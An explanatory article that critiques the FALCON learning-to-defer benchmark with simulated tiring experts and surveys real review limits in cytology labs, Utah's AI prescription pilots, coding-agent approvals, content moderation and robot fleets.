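The network gets no feedback on whether the expert's answers were right, so after 40 reviews it treats an expert who tires quickly the same as one who tires slowly. Mou and colleagues' system does get this feedback, but neither paper tests the other's method.

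| Dataset | Task | Test shifts | Expert's peak | Expert's lowest level | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object in small photographs | 50 of 200 images | 80–100% | 40–50% | 65.0% |
| Chaoyang | Four kinds of colon tissue | 20 of 100 images | 90–100% | 60–70% | 72.7% or 81.4% |
| Flickr10K | Eight emotions in photographs | 20 of 100 images | 80–100% | 30–40% | 60.9% |
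| MiceBone | Direction of collagen fibers in microscope images | 20 of 100 images | 90–100% | 60–70% | 81.8% |

Zhang and colleagues list four accuracy figures for the last three datasets, so the AI's accuracy on Chaoyang is uncertain. The order suggests the last two belong to Flickr10K and MiceBone. For CIFAR-100, they used a cleaned test set because about 10% of the original test images are copies or near-copies of training images.

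The simulation gives each shift a new expert and draws the expert's fatigue curve at random from the ranges in the table. The expert's accuracy peaks when the number of reviews reaches 2.5% to 10% of the shift's length, and is halfway through its decline at 25% to 50%. Some of these curves are implausible because the warm-up and the decline do not join smoothly. For example, a Flickr10K expert within the permitted ranges can be right 90% of the time on the tenth review and 72% on the eleventh.

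### The rival systems

Two of the four baselines are classic methods. The one-stage system, from Mozannar and Sontag, learns to label and to defer with shared features, while the two-stage system, from Madras and colleagues, learns the two tasks separately. The other two, L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, are for experts the system has not seen before. L2D-Pop uses a few examples of the expert's past labels, and EA-L2D uses an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each class. None of the four tracks the workload.

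Zhang and colleagues needed an expert answer for every image to train the rival systems, so they generated a complete sequence of answers for each training shift. The rivals therefore appear to have learned from an expert who had reviewed every image. On CIFAR-100, the published ranges imply that such an expert is right about 61% of the time over the whole shift, but about 85% of the time over the first 60 reviews. A rival that sends 60 images to review would therefore have learned from a much more tired expert than the one it works with. FALCON avoids this problem because its simulated expert tires only from the cases the policy defers.

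A fair comparison also requires all systems to have the same coverage. Researchers often rank the test images by deferral score after training and send the top ones to the expert. In their earlier paper on several experts, Zhang and colleagues reject this approach because a real system has to decide on each image as it arrives. They also found the ranking unreliable, because two versions of one method, trained for 60% and 20% coverage, gave quite different results when compared at the same coverage.

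Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the competing methods with the squared penalty from that earlier paper, which raises coverage. As published, the penalty applies only when coverage is too low. On CIFAR-100, an expert who reviews everything is less accurate than the AI, so a competing method may need an incentive to defer more. They do not explain how they provided one.

### Accuracy averaged over coverage

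Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against coverage, from 0 (the expert reviews everything) to 1 (the AI labels everything). Their main measure is the area under this curve multiplied by 100, which equals the average percentage accuracy over all levels of coverage. A lead of three points therefore means three more correct labels per 100 images on average.

| Dataset | FALCON | Best rival | Lead | Random deferral (estimate) |
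|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01 | 71.01 (L2D-Pop) | 3.00 | 68 |
| Chaoyang | 84.13 | 83.24 (one-stage) | 0.89 | 77 or 81 |
| Flickr10K | 64.40 | 63.26 (EA-L2D) | 1.14 | 63 |
| MiceBone | 86.08 | 84.61 (one-stage) | 1.47 | 82 |

Zhang and colleagues did not test random deferral, but their published settings are enough to estimate how well it would do. Suppose a random share $h$ of the $T$ images in a shift goes to review, the expert's accuracy on review number $j$ is $w(j)$, and the AI is right with probability $q$. The expected accuracy is then

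$$A(h) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{hT} w(j) + (1-h)\,T q\right].$$

The last column of the table averages this over all values of $h$ and over the range of fatigue curves.

On Flickr10K, the four competing methods scored between 61.8 and 63.3, no better than random deferral, and FALCON was only about one point better. On CIFAR-100, FALCON beat random deferral by six points, compared with three for the best competing method. EA-L2D scored 66.26 there, below random deferral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to EA-L2D estimating the expert's accuracy class by class, which works poorly with 100 classes.

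Each score is an average over three training runs, which differed little. The standard deviation was 0.11 points for FALCON on Chaoyang and 0.14 for the one-stage system. These figures leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 2,000 images, which gives an accuracy of 84% a standard error of about 0.8 points. Some of this error cancels out when systems are compared, because they all label the same images, but FALCON's lead of 0.89 points on Chaoyang is still less certain than the training runs suggest.

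The area under the curve also weights all levels of coverage equally, including those a particular hospital would never use. If a hospital wants 55 to 65 reviews in a shift of 100, only coverage between 0.35 and 0.45 matters, which is a tenth of the curve. Zhang and colleagues' plots are more useful here, and they show FALCON outperforming every method it was compared with at every level of coverage.

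### Slow and rapid fatigue

Zhang and colleagues also tested three specific fatigue curves on CIFAR-100. In the first, the expert's accuracy stays above 80%. In the second, it peaks after about 40 steps and then gradually declines. In the third, it falls from above 90% to below 50% in the first 80 steps. They tested each system twice on each curve, once after training on that curve and once after the general training with many random curves. They call the second test "zero-shot" because the system has not been trained on the curve being tested.

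| Fatigue | Training | FALCON | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | This curve | 79.58 | 78.78 | 0.80 |
| Almost none | General | 79.70 | 77.25 | 2.45 |
| Normal | This curve | 76.93 | 73.10 | 3.83 |
| Normal | General | 76.20 | 71.56 | 4.64 |
| Rapid | This curve | 72.36 | 67.36 | 5.00 |
| Rapid | General | 71.68 | 67.49 | 4.19 |

General training reduced FALCON's score by at most 0.73 points. Zhang and colleagues credit FALCON with adapting to unseen experts, but it gets no feedback on the expert's answers, so it cannot identify which curve the expert follows and uses the same policy for all of them. The rapid curve is also fairly similar to those in general training, which can include an expert who peaks at 100% and falls to 43% by the eightieth review.

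When the simulated expert's performance stayed almost constant, Zhang and colleagues report that no mixture of human and AI outperformed the better of the two alone. When the expert tired at a normal or rapid rate, the deferral systems outperformed both the human and the AI alone at intermediate coverage, which the researchers present as evidence for adaptive cooperation.

Random deferral would show much the same pattern, because the expert does fewer reviews and stays fresh. If the expert never tires, the accuracy of random deferral lies on a straight line between the AI's and the expert's, so it can't beat the better of the two. With the general fatigue curves on CIFAR-100, sending 60 of the 200 images to review at random gives an accuracy of about 71%, compared with 65% for the AI alone and 61% for the expert alone. A mixture can therefore beat both even if the system didn't choose its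 cases well.

Combining an AI with an expert can help even when the expert's accuracy is steady. In the invented shift with a radiologist whose accuracy stayed at 90%, the best mixture got 92.5 scans right, compared with 90 for the radiologist alone. That gain required the system to identify which scans the AI would label better than the radiologist. On CIFAR-100, the systems apparently could not find enough such images to make a difference.

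### Where FALCON's advantage comes from

Because the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on the number of earlier reviews, the expected number of correct labels in a shift with $n$ reviews is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(j) \;+ \sum_{i\ \text{not reviewed}} q(x_i),$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the AI's chance of being right about image $i$. The first sum is the same whichever images the expert reviews and whenever the reviews take place. For a given $n$, the best policy is therefore to send the $n$ images that the AI is most likely to get wrong. This is true for every fatigue curve, which may explain why FALCON did so well on curves it had not trained on.

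Fatigue affects how many reviews are worthwhile, but Zhang and colleagues compare the systems at equal coverage. A system that ignores the workload can still lose some accuracy by requesting too many reviews in one shift and too few in another. If a fixed rule is applied to 200 randomly chosen images, the number of reviews has a standard deviation of at most 7.1. Even where the fatigue curve is steepest, this variation would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

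FALCON's lead of three to five points on CIFAR-100 must therefore come mostly from something else. FALCON may be better at identifying the images that its AI gets wrong, or its AI may be more accurate than that of the one-stage system, which learns to label and defer at the same time. The other systems' training probably also contributed. They learned from an expert who had reviewed everything and so gave many wrong answers, which makes it harder to learn when a deferral helps. This would also explain why, when every system had trained on the fatigue curve in question, FALCON's lead was only 0.80 points with almost no fatigue but 5.00 points with rapid fatigue.

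A useful comparison would be a much simpler system that sends an image to review whenever the classifier's confidence in its label is below a threshold. If this system came close to 74 points on CIFAR-100, FALCON's more complicated training would have added little. All the systems may also have room to improve, because the deferral policies learn from the same images as the classifier. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, so the policies may train on too few of the mistakes they are supposed to catch.

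Zhang and colleagues ran one ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see how much that part matters. They added S5 layers to the one-stage system but trained it with its usual cross-entropy loss rather than PPO-Lagrangian. This training can't use a whole-number count of reviews, so they added up the probabilities of review instead. For example, three images with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 add 1.6 to the workload.

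The S5 layers improved the one-stage system at high coverage but made it worse at low coverage, and FALCON beat both versions throughout. Memory alone therefore does not account for FALCON's results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the CMDP, though, because the modified system also differed from FALCON in its loss, its measure of workload and how it controlled coverage. One could test the workload's contribution by training FALCON without the workload input and the memory layers, and the limits' contribution by replacing only FALCON's multipliers with a fixed penalty per review. On this benchmark, removing the workload should make little difference at a given coverage.

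### How realistic the experts are

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are simulated, that people may tire in different ways, and that some cases are more tiring than others. In the simulation, every review adds the same amount of fatigue, and experts recover only at the end of a shift.

These simplifications could make FALCON look better than it would perform in a hospital. A good deferral policy sends difficult images to the expert, and real experts make more mistakes on those. But a realistic benchmark would also give FALCON more chance to benefit from planning, for example by saving the expert's best hours for the hardest images.

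For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from Cowley and Gale's study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They gave the simulated expert this accuracy on the Chaoyang colon slides, and FALCON again did better than competing methods without further training. Only the rate of decline came from real people, and the expert's errors still did not depend on the images. The share of cancers found in mammograms is also a different measure from accuracy on four kinds of colon tissue.

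Zhang and colleagues describe the clinical curve as a close match to their normal-fatigue setting. But the clinical curve drops by 12 percentage points, while their simulated pathologists can lose 20 to 40 points. It also starts slightly below their lowest starting accuracy of 80%. The English breast screening trial found no decline in cancer detection over 200 women, so even a 12-point drop may be more than a hospital should expect.

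Two of the datasets already contain labels from real specialists. In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues used three pathologists with accuracies of 88%, 91% and 99% as the experts for Chaoyang, and eight annotators with accuracies of 84% to 86% for MiceBone. FALCON's simulated pathologist is right only about 76% of the time when reviewing a whole shift of 100 slides. Replaying the real labels, as Mou and colleagues did with crowd workers, would be a better test because the errors would depend on the image. Someone would still have to measure how the pathologists' accuracy changes with workload.

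Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, credits FALCON with the idea of an expert who tires as the system defers more cases, and applies it to people who approve the actions of coding agents. Turan notes that the findings about fatigue come from a model, not from measurements of people.

### Whether the shifts stayed within their limits

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many shifts ended outside their limits, such as the band of 55% to 65% of images reviewed. Their test procedure already calculates the coverage of every shift, so they could easily add this count. More test shifts would also help, because if none of 20 shifts broke a limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, compared with 6% if none of 50 did.

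The accuracy results don't show whether FALCON meets its coverage target either. Each plot shows the coverage a system actually had, so the comparison can be fair even if the system missed its target. FALCON also switches from random actions in training to the most likely action in testing, which can change the number of reviews. A hospital would need to see both the requested and actual number of reviews for each shift.

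It is also unclear how much the number of reviews depends on the training settings. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for constrained training, uses the same starting value and step size for its multiplier as FALCON, but its example sets a cost limit of 25 per episode, while FALCON's limits are shares below 1. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying other starting values or step sizes.

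It is also unclear how the experiments discounted future reviews. Zhang and colleagues' text sets the discount factor for reviews to 1, but their printed algorithm applies the general factor of 0.99. If the experiments followed the algorithm, a review of the last image in a 200-image shift would count only 14% as much as a review of the first in the total the cost critic learns from. The policy would then give too little weight to how a review now changes the number of reviews much later in the shift.

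## Where limits on human reviews matter in practice

Laboratories, regulators and software companies already set upper or lower limits on how much work people review. The table describes five settings in CMDP terms.

| Setting | Shift | What has a cost of 1 | Ceiling | Floor | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening in US laboratories | 24 hours | One slide | 100 per person, or a lower personal limit | A second reading of 10% of negative cases | Federal government and laboratory |
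| AI prescriptions for acne in Utah | A stage of the pilot, later a month | One case | None | Every case at first, later 10% | Company and state |
| Coding agents | A working day | One request for approval | As many as the user can check with care | Actions that always need approval | Developer or user |
| Content moderation | An hour | One post | What the moderators on duty can handle | Enough posts to check the AI | Platform |
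| Delivery robots | Each moment | One robot receiving help | The number of operators | None | Owner of the fleet |

The limits in the first two rows are fixed quotas people set, not the output of a trained CMDP. The work on agents and robots below comes from simulations.

### Reading slides in US laboratories

Cytotechnologists examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. Most slides have none. US federal rules (in the eCFR) set a hard limit of 100 slides per person in 24 hours, across all the laboratories where that person works. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each, so someone who spends only four hours on slides may examine 50.

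Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a maximum for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reconsider it at least every six months. Laboratories may not use 100 as a performance target. In New York State, the standards of the Wadsworth Center (2021), the state's public health laboratory, allow only 80 gynecologic slides. A draft revision from the Wadsworth Center (2026) recommends that laboratory directors consider the views of supervisors and on-site pathologists when setting the limit.

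The federal rules also require a second qualified person to re-examine at least 10% of the gynecologic cases that screeners call negative, before the patients get their results. The laboratory must choose these cases at random and include some from patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. This minimum applies to second readings across the whole laboratory, whereas the maximum limits how many first readings one person can do. A CMDP would need a separate cost and cost critic for each.

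A random second reading of one case in ten catches few errors directly. If 5 of every 1,000 negative results are wrong, it finds, on average, one of the ten errors in every 2,000 results. It also measures each screener's accuracy for the personal limit, but imprecisely. Suppose a screener reports 70 negative cases a day for 125 days, and 0.5% of them are wrong. The second reader would check 875 of these cases and find about 4.4 errors on average. For a colleague who makes twice as many mistakes, the average would be 8.8. By chance, the worse screener would appear at least as good as the better one about one time in seven.

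A learned policy could add a second reading of the negative slides that an AI rates most suspicious. If half of the missed abnormalities were in the most suspicious tenth, rereading that tenth would find 2.5 errors per 1,000 negative results, five times as many as rereading a random tenth. The laboratory should keep these slides separate from the random sample it uses to measure screeners' error rates. Suspicious slides contain more errors than usual, so including them would make every screener look worse and every personal limit too strict.

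The policy's count would also need to include slides a screener had already examined elsewhere that day. A system that counted only its own slides could send someone past 100 without detecting it.

### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The review requirements loosen in three stages (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

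| Stage | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

The company can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

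These numbers come from the company's proposal, which became part of a contract with the state. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months and every party must sign any change to the safety protocol. A learned policy could therefore suggest additional reviews, but it could not lower the required minimum by itself. The contract also specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such an agreement alone and must work with the agency that regulates the profession.

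The first stage can detect large problems but not small ones. If physicians would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, and each patient counts once, the chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients is about 6%. But if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 such patients, that upper bound would fall to 0.6%.

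In the third stage, a fault could go unnoticed for some time. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 1% of them wrong. A random 10% sample would contain one of the ten errors on average, but 35% of the time it would contain none. A policy could improve the odds by adding cases to the sample that resemble earlier mistakes or that differ from anything in the first two stages. The hospital's idea of a smaller floor for each part of the shift would help too, because with a monthly sample, an error from the first week might not be reviewed until the fourth.

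Utah used a similar design for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In five months of results, physicians generally agreed with the AI. But the sample was small and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

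In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to staged review in general, because it makes human checks episodic instead of continuous.

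The board's complaint about consultation would apply regardless of the number of reviews. Public Citizen's objection is partly about that number, and whether it holds depends on which errors the later samples can detect. A ten percent sample of a large program can reveal a common error quickly, but a rare and serious one might go unnoticed until a patient has a side effect.

### Approving the actions of coding agents

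Coding agents run commands, edit files and deploy software, and many pause for a person's approval before a risky step. Software frameworks provide this pause as a ready-made function, but Turan notes that developers usually decide by intuition which actions should trigger it.

Turan's simulation tests how many actions an agent should send to review when the reviewer gets tired. It uses 125 actions, which Turan labeled by hand: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. If the reviewer had already received $\ell$ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action was

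$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big).$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. A dangerous action gets through if the software allows it or the reviewer misses it.

| Capacity $C$ | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that got through | The same if the person reviews everything |
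|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending fewer actions to review made the system safer. This result follows from the reviewer's decline, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The percentages also depend heavily on the test set. Two thirds of its actions were dangerous and most were hard to judge, so the best share to review, around two thirds, is no guide to ordinary programming, where an agent's actions are mostly harmless.

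Before adding fatigue, Turan had calculated which cut-off gave the lowest penalty for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe action. With these values, the best policy was to send almost everything to review. A developer who tests an agent with a perfect simulated reviewer could therefore choose a setting that overwhelms a real one.

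The order of the actions also seems to matter. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, the formula would give 61%, 52% and 36% for the last column of the table. The published figures are three to eight points higher, which suggests that many dangerous actions came late, when the reviewer was tired. In FALCON's simulation, the order made no difference because a tired expert was equally likely to mislabel any image. Here, fatigue causes harm only when an action is dangerous, since approving a safe action is correct even if the reviewer did not read it.

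A learned policy could do better than a fixed cut-off by raising the cut-off as the number of requests grows. For example, if the reviewer has one careful check left and the agent is due to deploy its code in the evening, the agent should install an ordinary software package in the afternoon without asking, so that the check is still available for the deployment.

Training such a policy requires agreement about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If a company's human reviewers disagreed as much as these simulated ones, it would have to decide whose labels set the reward.

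Past approvals are an unreliable guide to which requests are necessary. If tired users approve everything, a system that learns from their clicks will treat its requests as unnecessary. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping permissions in a separate record that only verified consent can change, so forty approvals of similar commands do not count as permission for the next one. The survey models an agent's choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as a constrained decision process in which the user's attention and workload are hidden from the system. It uses this model as an "analytical language" and does not assume that existing systems solve it.

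### Sharing moderators and robot operators

A platform that moderates posts may have steady review capacity but an uneven flow of posts. Suppose ten moderators can each check 60 posts an hour, or 600 in total. If the AI defers 660 posts an hour, the queue grows by 60 every hour. After eight hours, 480 posts are waiting, and a new one will wait 48 minutes. A daily quota of 4,800 reviews would not prevent delays if most of the posts arrived in the evening.

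*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* treats content moderation as a queueing problem. A policy that accounts for queue length can send moderators fewer borderline posts when they are behind and more when they have time. The platform may still want to set a minimum for reviews of posts that seem harmless, so that it can check the AI.

Robot fleets raise a similar problem, except that a robot may get stuck until someone helps it. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies fleets of delivery robots that share a smaller team of operators. Each operator can control one robot at a time, and can also help a robot that is still moving so that it is less likely to get stuck.

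In an invented example, a single operator oversees two robots, one stuck and the other about to cross a busy road. Guiding the second robot across takes one minute and lowers its chance of getting stuck from 40% to 5%. If freeing a stuck robot takes six minutes, this guidance saves 2.1 minutes on average, while the first robot loses one minute by waiting. The operator should therefore guide the second robot first, although the stuck one looks more urgent.

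Computing the best allocation for a whole fleet quickly becomes infeasible as the fleet grows. A robot with ten waypoints on its route has 21 possible states, so ten such robots have about 17 trillion combined states. Dahiya and colleagues use an approximation called the *Whittle index*, which considers each robot separately and adds a penalty for every moment of help. The robot's index is the penalty at which helping it is as good as leaving it alone. The $M$ operators then help the $M$ robots with the highest indices.

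This charge plays the same role as the multiplier in a CMDP. The fleet must stay within its number of operators at every moment, so the system ranks the robots. If the limit applied only on average, a single fixed charge could determine which robots get help. The ranking makes sense only if raising the charge never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that needs help, and Dahiya and colleagues give conditions for checking this. In their simulations, the index policy was nearly optimal and outperformed a reactive policy and policies that looked one or two steps ahead.

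When an operator goes home, the system can use the same index to help one fewer robot, whereas a conventional MDP would have to be solved again. But the method assumes that the chances of success and failure are known and that all operators are identical. It also doesn't limit how often one operator helps during a shift. Adding such a limit would require counting how often each operator has helped, and the system could no longer treat the robots as separate problems.

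### Choosing the reviews that change the most

A system with a limited number of reviews may be tempted to spend them on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes reviews on errors that the reviewer cannot easily fix. They rank answers from a language model by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence, $h$ is how serious the error would be, and $q$ is the cost of the review.

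The benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allows 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone sent about 142 wrong answers to review, and ranking by review value sent 144, the most possible. But the benchmark's rules could correct only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by review value. Ranking by review value therefore reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

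Despite the improvement, ranking by review value left more of the serious errors unreviewed. It selected nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to correct from a table, while a conclusion that contradicts the evidence may need rewriting. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by seriousness, the share left unreviewed was 11.9 percentage points higher than with ranking by risk.

No people took part in the experiment, and a review counts as useful only when a fixed rule can correct the answer. A real reviewer who could not repair a dangerous answer might still stop it from reaching the user. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the benefit of prioritizing answers that are easy to correct, at least where withholding an answer is acceptable.

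Park and colleagues' basic point still applies to the hospital. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of labeling one scan correctly and the radiologist has a 55% chance. For a second scan, their chances are 75% and 95%. The AI is more likely to mislabel the first scan, but a review raises the chance of a correct label by only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second. A system trained on simulated experts like FALCON's, who read every image equally well, could learn to send real radiologists scans that they can't read reliably either.

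### When a floor produces careless checks

A reviewer can meet a floor on reviews without reading anything. If a radiologist has time for 40 careful reviews, a floor of 55 leads to at least 15 that are rushed or careless, and possibly to less care with all of them. A careless review still adds 1 to the total, so the floor counts as met in the CMDP.

Utah's target of 95% agreement has the same weakness. A physician who approves every prescription unread would produce 100% agreement and help the pilot reach its next stage. A second physician helps only if at least one of the two checks the prescriptions. In a stronger test, physicians would write their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

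A company could also insert wrong prescriptions on purpose and count how many the physician catches, making sure that none reaches a patient. Ten such tests are enough to identify a very careless reviewer. A physician who catches 90% of errors has a 99% chance of finding at least seven of the ten, while one who catches 30% has only a 1% chance. These tests take up reviews, so the hospital would have to count them toward its limit on reviews.

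Time records can also help. US cytology laboratories must record the number of slides each person examines and the hours spent examining them. An implausible pace is a good reason to check someone's results, but speed alone does not prove carelessness. Mammogram readers in England, for example, got faster over a session without detecting fewer cancers. If someone's results are poor, lowering the minimum number of reviews may be the better remedy.

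### When a ceiling leaves a dangerous case unseen

Once physicians reach a strict limit of 65 reviews, the AI must label the next scan without them, even if it shows a possible emergency. Existing rules avoid this by exempting certain cases from the limit. In the third stage of the Utah pilot, a physician reviews every case with an escalation or a side effect, however many there are. In cytology, a technical supervisor must confirm every gynecologic slide on which a screener finds an abnormality, and slides that someone has already examined need not count toward the supervisor's limit of 100.

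An emergency review that is exempt from the legal limit still adds to the radiologist's workload. A CMDP should therefore give the review a cost of 0 in the constraint for that limit but still add 1 to the workload in the state. Otherwise, the model would treat a radiologist who had just handled ten emergencies the same as one who had handled none.

A hospital that wants to limit its total reviews can reserve some for emergencies. Suppose emergencies occur independently and average five per shift. If the hospital limits total reviews to 65 per shift and ordinary reviews to 56, it has nine left for emergencies, which is enough in about 97% of shifts. In the other 3%, it has to either exceed the limit or leave some emergencies unreviewed, and it should decide in advance which to do.

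Some cases can wait for review. Patients with acne can usually get their prescription a day later, and a laboratory can leave a slide for the next morning. A third action, holding the case until the next shift, would let the policy keep a firm limit on reviews without forcing an unsupervised decision. Held cases would use part of the next day's reviews, and the penalty for holding a case should reflect the harm from delay.

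The remaining option is to hire more people. Because the federal limit on slides applies to each person, a laboratory with 450 slides a day needs at least five screeners. A hospital can use the multiplier to judge whether hiring more staff is worthwhile. At a multiplier of 0.10 and six minutes per review, an extra hour of the radiologist's time would prevent one wrong label.

### When equal counts hide unequal work

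Cytology laboratories have long used weighted counts for slides that take less time. Some imaging devices select parts of a slide, called fields of view, for a person to check. If the person sees nothing abnormal there, the slide counts as 0.5. If something looks abnormal, the person must examine the whole slide, which then counts as 1.5, as CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains. In an example from CAP Today, a day with 80 slides of the first kind and 20 of the second counts as $80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 1.5 = 70$.

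With weights like these, the workload of a review is unknown when the system assigns it. A slide with a 5% chance of needing a full examination has an expected workload of 0.55, while one with a 60% chance has 1.10. The expected workload is enough to enforce a limit on the average. To enforce a hard limit of 100, the system must stop assigning slides once the total passes 98.5, because the next one might add 1.5.

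The weights can also discourage careful work. Under a limit of 100, a screener could get through 200 slides if none needed a full examination, 143 if a fifth did, and 66 if all did. A screener under pressure to finish the day's slides would therefore benefit from overlooking a doubtful cell. The American Society of Cytopathology's recommendation, which CAP Today's example illustrates, assumes that at least 15% to 20% of slides get a full examination. A laboratory could check against that assumption and investigate screeners who fully examine a much smaller share.

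The society presents its rates as a maximum average for the laboratory, not for each person, because speed varies between screeners, between slides and from hour to hour. The drawback is that an average does not show how the work is divided. Two screeners with counts of 100 and 40 have the same average as two with 70 each.

Gill (2012) argued in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, that almost any limit below the existing ones (100 slides a day by hand and 170 or 200 with an imaging device) would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. Personal limits account for some of the differences between people, although six months of second readings measure those differences poorly. Personal limits don't help with an unusually hard batch of slides on one afternoon, so screeners also need to be free to stop before they reach the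 limit.
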